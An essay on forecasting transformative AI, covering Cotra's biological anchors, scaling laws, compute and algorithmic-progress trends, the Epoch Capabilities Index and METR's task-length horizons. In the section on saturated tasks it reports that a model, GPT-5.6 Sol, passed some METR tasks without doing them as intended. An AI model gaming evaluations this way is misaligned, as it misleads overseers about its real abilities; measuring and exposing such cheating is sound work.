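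Karnofsky considers Moravec's forecast a success by the standards of its kind. Most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 was much closer to the truth. Karnofsky adds that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades, which somewhat weakens Platt's law as a criticism of such forecasts.

Yudkowsky replied to the idea of a bound by arguing that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective notes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, although developers did add a method that lets models reason at length before they answer.

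An upper limit on the computing power needed cannot show that AI is far away, but many readers took the 2050 median to mean that it was. Cotra encouraged this reading to some extent. She thought that cheaper routes to AI made her dates too late and that overlooked obstacles made them too early, so she called the result a rough central estimate. Karnofsky said more clearly that the report gives someone who expects AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their mind. In a post on his blog, Cold Takes, he drew conclusions that depend on fewer assumptions, including that even the extreme requirements at the top of the range will probably become affordable this century. That conclusion is useful to someone who doubts that AI will ever matter, but it is little help in forecasting the next five years.

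### Only successful planets have observers

The evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper limit, because its 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation evolution used on a planet where it succeeded in producing human intelligence. The case for treating it as the safest upper limit is that evolution succeeded without foresight, so engineers with the same amount of computation should be able to do so too. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2012 paper by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines this argument.

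Suppose that only one planet in a million with early animals ever produces a species as intelligent as humans. Repeating the process would then take a million attempts on average, or 10^47 FLOP in total. The inhabitants of a successful planet would count only their own planet's history and arrive at 10^41 FLOP. Only successful planets have anyone to make the estimate, so we may learn very little about the odds from our own existence. At Cotra's rate of falling prices, a millionfold increase in the computation required would take another fifty years to become affordable.

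Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose the universe is so large that intelligence appears somewhere in any case, and that two rates are equally likely at the outset, with either one planet in a thousand or one in a billion producing intelligent observers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. All of those observers live on planets where intelligence evolved, whichever rate is correct, so the odds stay even. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. The higher rate produces a million times as many observers, so the odds become a million to one in its favor. Philosophers have found serious problems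 with both assumptions.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee we would find. One piece of evidence is the short time between apes and humans, which the lockpicking example in the previous section drew on. Another is that a kind of intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses can solve problems and learn, but their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system. Humans would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid, so octopus intelligence is evidence that evolution can turn a simple nervous system into a flexible brain without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the argument largely survives.

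That seems fair for Cotra's purposes. The origin of life and of complex cells may have been wildly improbable, but an AI developer doesn't have to repeat them, and her count starts with the first neurons. The octopus doesn't show how hard the last steps were, because no octopus has developed language or technology. A more practical weakness is that the 10^41 figure includes only computation inside nervous systems. Anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could take far more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

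The three horizon anchors start from how much computation a working brain performs, which is the same whether or not evolution was lucky, so that luck doesn't affect them in the same way. They do assume that developers can find a suitable training method without needing the same luck.

### Cotra's parameters six years later

Cotra (2022) revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. In mid-January 2026 she predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March her forecast again seemed clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence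 (2026).

Alexander's retrospective compares the 2020 model's inputs with what happened. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements.

Spending on AI and the price of computation came out close to the forecast, which is impressive given that Cotra had in effect predicted the data centre boom. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. The big miss was algorithmic progress. She expected training to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%, or threefold. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. (The worked example above grows more slowly than that after 2025, but Cotra expected a burst of spending before then.)

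Cotra based her figure mainly on one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation was needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program. The requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, partly because she expected faster progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than towards transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves far more quickly on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task by 2019. Her adjustment accounted for the smaller part of the error, since even a 16-month halving time means only a 1.7-fold gain each year. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

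The anchors have held up better. Alexander thinks AI has already passed the point where a horizon of seconds would have been enough, and that a horizon of years is probably unnecessary because people split most long projects into shorter tasks. That leaves hours to days, in the middle of Cotra's range, and using that anchor alone barely changes the model's result. He admits that it is hard to tell whether this is due to good method or luck. He agrees with Yudkowsky's earlier argument that AI would arrive before 2050 with or without a new paradigm.

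The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 3 × 10^11 times what GPT-3 used in 2020. As a rough correction, if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from that level, it reaches the requirement in about 21 years, in 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11 years, until 2031.

Crox got a similar date from a more elaborate model. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's work to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Crox's updated inputs, the model gives about 2030. Faster growth alone moved Davidson's central scenario only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's judgement, which has little to do with biology, that the models of 2024 could already do a few per cent of AI research tasks. This implied a much lower requirement for full automation.

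Alexander says that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect, but this is weak confirmation because those expectations are also forecasts. Correcting the forecast in 2020 would have required Cotra to raise both her rate of algorithmic gains and her limit on them.

Two critics had identified the weak point before the data were available. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two growth rates, and that the rate for algorithms came from a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and objected that she had entered the key rates as fixed numbers. She spread her probabilities across biological estimates spanning thirteen orders of magnitude, but allowed almost no uncertainty about how fast algorithms would improve. As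 a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

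## Trends in language models' training compute, prediction error and efficiency

Cotra's forecast missed mainly because effective compute grew much faster than she expected. Researchers measure that growth from records of how much computation developers use to train language models and how much computation better methods save. They also track how much each increase lowers the models' prediction error. These trends have all been fairly smooth, so forecasters often extend them several years ahead, but it is harder to predict what the resulting models could do.

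### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, its training data and the computation they spend on it. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula that became standard:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss per token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.
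- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data.

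Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size (N) against data (D). Enlarging the model alone shrinks only A/N^a, and the loss can never fall below E + B/D^b. Kaplan's group advised spending most of any extra computation on bigger models. Hoffmann's group found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation should go to a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan's 2020 curves were smooth, but they were a poor guide to training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the causes that later researchers found for Kaplan's error, including the small size of the test models and a parameter count that left out part of each model.

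With balanced scaling, the reducible part of the loss, L − E, is roughly proportional to C^(−0.154), where L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, C is training compute and the exponent is from Hoffmann et al. For example, if E is 1.9 and a model has a loss of 2.4, the reducible part is 0.5.

1. The reducible loss is 2.4 − 1.9 = 0.5.
2. Ten times more compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.154) = 0.70, which leaves 0.35.
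3. The new loss is 1.9 + 0.35 = 2.25.

The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from e^(−2.4), or 9.1%, to e^(−2.25), or 10.5%. Another tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss only to 2.15.

The exponent varies with the training text and with how developers divide it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, at which ten times more compute removes 19% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 1,700 times the compute instead of about 90 times.

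Developers no longer follow the 2022 rule closely. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), frontier models train on up to 100 times more data than the rule recommends for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### How long training compute can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year. Together these roughly account for the growth in compute, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

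The rate is less certain for the newest models because companies publish little about them. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and unavoidable delays in training computations. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take a little under four years at the current growth rate.

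Power supply has so far kept up with the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold a year. Chips also do about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year, so the computing capacity of the largest site grows about 3.2-fold a year. The rest of the growth in training compute comes mostly from longer training. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the increase in training time at 1.4-fold a year, which brings growth in training compute to 4.5-fold a year. But there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on current trends developers will reach that limit in about 2027. Growth would then fall to roughly 3.2-fold a year unless they built data centres faster or spread each run over several sites.

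Bigger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued this in 2025 and gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI's dashboard now projects that by January 2028 Hyperion will have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site, so construction seems to be ahead of that schedule.

Chip production could become the tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much more slowly than training compute. Leading companies have made up the difference partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that within a few years their share may be so large that their computing power can grow only as fast as total production. Capital spending on AI is already close to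 $1 trillion a year, which makes it hard to speed up production much.

The supply of text is limited too. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run short at about the time growth in compute slows. Developers can generate synthetic data, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace new text, which they call a crucial question. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

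Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* concluded that exponential growth would probably continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. Growth of three- to fivefold a year until 2028 looks like a safe assumption. Fivefold annual growth until 2030 would require faster chip production or construction.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

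Researchers can't read algorithmic progress off a list of models, because newer models usually have both better methods and more computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, separated the two by adding time to the scaling law. They replaced N with an effective model size,

N × e^(g × (Y − Y0))

where Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a base year and g is the rate to be estimated. They did the same for D, with a separate rate. A model from a later year then counts as if it were larger and had more data than it really did. They fitted the equation to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on the same few collections of text.

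Compute is proportional to model size times data (N × D), so their growth rates add. If better methods doubled effective model size every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute would double every 1/(1/12 + 1/24) = 8 months. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Growth in computation still contributed more to the fall in loss than better methods did.

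Compute and methods improved together, a problem that also weakens the regression for chess programs. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, accepts that this assumption could be a serious flaw. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

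Gundlach and colleagues tested the methods by replacing the modern components of a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with older ones, one at a time. They measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 22-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. They measured only an eightfold improvement, which left nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

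Training both designs at several sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply with computation, so its advantage grew from 8-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating both trends to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. Changing from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Hoffmann's multiplies this by 3.7, and all the other changes counted multiply it by only 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might give only a 20-fold gain, less than a decade of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

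If this is right, the eight-month halving was smooth because compute grew smoothly and two changes, made years apart, became more valuable as developers trained larger models, rather than because new ideas arrived steadily. The measured rate of progress then depends on which old method serves as the baseline. If a company keeps training the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute every year and invents nothing, its methods will seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a basic Transformer.

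This also undermines forecasts that multiply separate projections of compute and algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If the Transformer's advantage is a power of compute, growth of only twofold a year would cut the apparent annual improvement from 63% to about 27%. A shortage of electricity or chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

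However, the experiments used very small models. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure relies on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in its slope would change the result greatly. Ho reasonably calls this a heroic extrapolation. The study supports the claim that efficiency gains can depend on scale much more strongly than it supports the 88% share.

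It also did not vary the training text, whereas Patel and Han trained models with every combination of the public methods and public datasets typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, changing both would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two overlap. Data may matter less at the frontier, because small models benefit most from carefully filtered text and the tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

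| Estimate | Basis | Compute saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of about 230 models | 2.8-fold (about 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, not extrapolated | 1.57-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's own judgement, including training after the first stage | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and even similar ones can mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known estimates, all equivalent to halving times of six to eight months. It argues that two are misleading measures of training efficiency and that the third concerns the cost of running models. Savings of several-fold a year are likely at the frontier, but forecasters know the rate only very roughly.

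### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss measures prediction, whereas most people care about what a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

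Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty (no longer compute and data). The benchmark's slope, s, determines how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. The equation has the same form as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the second player.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link those tests, much as testers compare distant chess engines through a chain of opponents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to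 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A 14-point gain would raise a score of 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI, or to about 75% on WeirdML. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5, released a little over a year earlier. Epoch AI describes the rise since 2024 as linear, so as of early November the index did not show the doubling in pace that METR estimates has occurred inside Anthropic.

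The 2024 acceleration is less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper dates it to April 2024, before any reasoning model was released, and estimates that progress became 1.95 times as fast. When they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's measurements of task length show a similar change, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that both series could share a measurement artefact. It also notes that the size of an ECI point, like that of an IQ point, depends on the assumptions of the statistical model.

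An overall score also doesn't show how models' strengths differ between fields. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index but scored 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are.

### Which abilities correspond to which loss

The main objection to all this comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that people often succeed in extending a steady line for another year or two, but objects that nobody knows what a model will be able to do at a given point on the line. Perplexity, a common measure of prediction error, is e^L, so the model in the earlier example improves from a perplexity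 of 11.0 to 9.5. Those numbers don't show how well the better model plays chess, let alone whether it could kill everyone, so developers have to run it to find out.

Language models' chess ratings support the objection, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating was higher than any estimate for o3, a much more capable model overall. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the same variety across other tasks, where some scores rise steadily as models grow, others level off and a few get worse.

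But for many tasks researchers can now predict scores fairly well. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, it predicted the model's average performance on a set of programming problems from runs that used up to a thousand times less compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested such predictions on twelve benchmarks, using the formula

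−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy after an adjustment for lucky guesses, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If Q is 50% and α is 0.2, ten times more compute reduces −ln Q from 0.69 to 0.44 and raises accuracy to 65%. They fitted the constants on smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models that used up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about two percentage points. Predicting the loss first and then converting it into accuracy gave errors about three times as large, so the forecaster may not need the missing conversion from loss to ability.

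A 6.7-fold increase is only about 14 months of growth at the current rate. The formula also works only when a model scores clearly above chance, and Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than five points above chance. The formula can't predict when a model will first gain an ability that smaller models lack, and this is the case where Erdil advised against extrapolating.

Finished products are even harder to predict, because companies do a lot more training after pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built its leading models for 18 months on a single base model, GPT-4o, and the gains came from later training. Pretraining loss would not have reflected those gains.

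Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, took this later training into account. For each level of first-stage compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of finished open-weight models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. They then checked whether curves fitted to models from one period held for models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising because newer models scored higher with the same first-stage compute. These checks extended only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute already observed, so they are weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

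Outsiders have little data for relating compute to ability in the leading closed models. Only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit have both a compute estimate and a measured time horizon. On familiar tests, a forecast one year ahead can be accurate to within a few points. Forecasters don't have a similar basis for predicting the abilities people most want warning of, such as doing a research team's work unaided, because no series of scores yet tracks partial progress towards them.

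### The same shape as the chess line

In both chess and language modeling, steady improvement requires exponential growth in computation. Chess ratings rose by about 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper finds that, among language models built with the same methods and data, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Tenfold more compute adds about 0.39 units on the paper's original scale, or roughly ten ECI points.

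The division between compute and software also looks similar to the one Grace found for chess. Fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 0.27 units a year, half of the 0.55 that the paper measured at the frontier. But the slope behind this estimate comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and compute's share ranges from about 35% to 60% depending on the family used. The paper estimates a sixfold annual saving from better methods, but estimates based on these families range from no saving to 50-fold.

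The chess line stayed straight partly because programmers kept redesigning their engines. No one has comparable data on a single language model recipe across six decades of hardware. A given Elo lead has the same effect on the odds of winning at any level, but the effect of an ECI gain depends on the benchmark. A 14-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 19 on ARC-AGI and 3 on WeirdML.

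The biggest difference from chess is how fast computing power has grown. It took about seven years to increase tenfold in chess, while developers of language models have achieved a tenfold increase about every 17 months. If their compute grew only as fast as it did in chess, this growth would add between one and two ECI points a year instead of about seven.

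## Trends in the length of tasks language models can complete

An ECI score of 166 ranks a model against others but doesn't show how much of a person's work it could take over. METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring this. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR's chart of horizons against release dates shows what is probably the most influential trend in AI forecasting. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes AI companies competing for the highest point on the chart and investors searching it for signs of a slowdown.

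### From timed tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated the first horizons in five steps:

1. They put together 170 tasks that a computer can score. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
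2. They paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the length.
3. They ran each model on each task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code, and marked every run as a success or a failure.
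4. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its success rate to task length.
5. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points.

The curve in step 4 is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with the logarithm of task length in place of the opponent's rating.

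OpenAI's GPT-5 is a convenient example. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on a forum, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.81. The whole curve follows from these numbers:

| Task length for a human | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
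| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a single faulty task could change the estimate.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

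### The 2025 line and its revisions

The longest 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 by April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

To project the line forward, a forecaster converts the target into doublings. Take a month of full-time work, which is 167 hours.

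1. 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 91 times o3's 110 minutes.
2. A 91-fold increase takes log2(91) ≈ 6.5 doublings.
3. At 207 days each, 6.5 doublings take about 1,350 days, which gives the end of 2028.

Kwa and colleagues put the date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The example gives a date near the early end of that range because o3 was already above the long-run trend line. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, the same calculation gives June 2027. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of this faster rate at the time, since the horizon doubled every 143 days when they counted only models from 2024.

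In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the task set with a larger one of 228 tasks, which includes more long tasks. The long-run doubling time changed only slightly, to 196 days, but the horizons of individual models changed more. GPT-5's rose to about three hours. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

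| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

If the time horizon of the best models had kept doubling every 207 days after o3, it would have reached about five hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is close to what the earlier trend predicted. The interval spans a factor of twelve, or 3.6 doublings, which is about two years of progress at the 207-day rate.

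The longer record is better evidence that growth has sped up. Going from o1's 40 minutes to 5.3 hours in fourteen months requires the horizon to double every 4.7 months, and reaching 12 hours in that time requires a doubling every 3.4 months. Growth since late 2024 has therefore probably been faster than the 2025 line. It is much less clear whether growth sped up again in early 2026, and Lee warned in April that this apparent speed-up could be a statistical artefact.

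In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, she guessed 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the horizon would fall between 15 and 40. After seeing Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

### When models solve nearly all the tasks

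METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the tasks include some that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If a model solved every task, moving the curve further right would always improve the fit, so the best-fitting horizon would be infinite. When a model fails only a few tasks, the estimate depends heavily on those tasks and on choices such as the regularisation penalty.

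Opus 4.6 was close to this situation. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite that take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR had also estimated the lengths of many of these tasks rather than timing people on them. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

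Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a model got a passing score without doing the task as intended, and in June 2026 they found some by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

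The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but Cotra doubts that time horizons still make sense at several weeks. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among themselves, but they can usually divide a month-long software project, and they should nearly always divide a year-long one. If large projects are bundles of smaller tasks, models that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some models managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. If it works even partly, the abilities of teams of models would grow faster than the chart suggests.

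### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected to the chart soon after it appeared. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the premise flawed, because METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to spatial problems that are easy for people but hard for AI, and to other tasks that AI finishes quickly but that would take a person an extremely long time.

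Within METR's suite, the time a task takes humans predicts models' success fairly well, and its logarithm explains about 80% of the variation in their average success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that each tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and o1's was 40, so most of that tenfold gain, unlike the gains since then, came in the range where difficulty barely increases with length.

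The human times are uncertain. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. In METR's original data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more. Those who failed would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so METR's method makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally shifts the trend line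 without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which the public data can neither confirm nor rule out. The longest tasks would then look too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models.

Critics also object to the 50% success threshold, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. This is a good defence of the growth rate, but the choice of threshold still affects forecast dates. An 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind it, so a forecaster who needs 80% reliability would need to add about 16 months at the 2025 rate.

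Higher reliability could take much longer than that. If a model had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task, its success rate would halve with every additional h minutes, where h is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of h. The real gap is wider, presumably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others, which is consistent with this explanation. A model that can complete many long tasks may therefore still be unable to complete some short ones.

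After estimating time horizons for software tasks, METR did the same in other fields and found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore does not indicate how long a legal or medical task the same model could complete.

### Well-specified tasks and messier ones

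A METR task has clear instructions and an automatic scorer, and the model rarely has to deal with other people or limited resources. Witkin's main complaint is that real work is often different. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged these differences and scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

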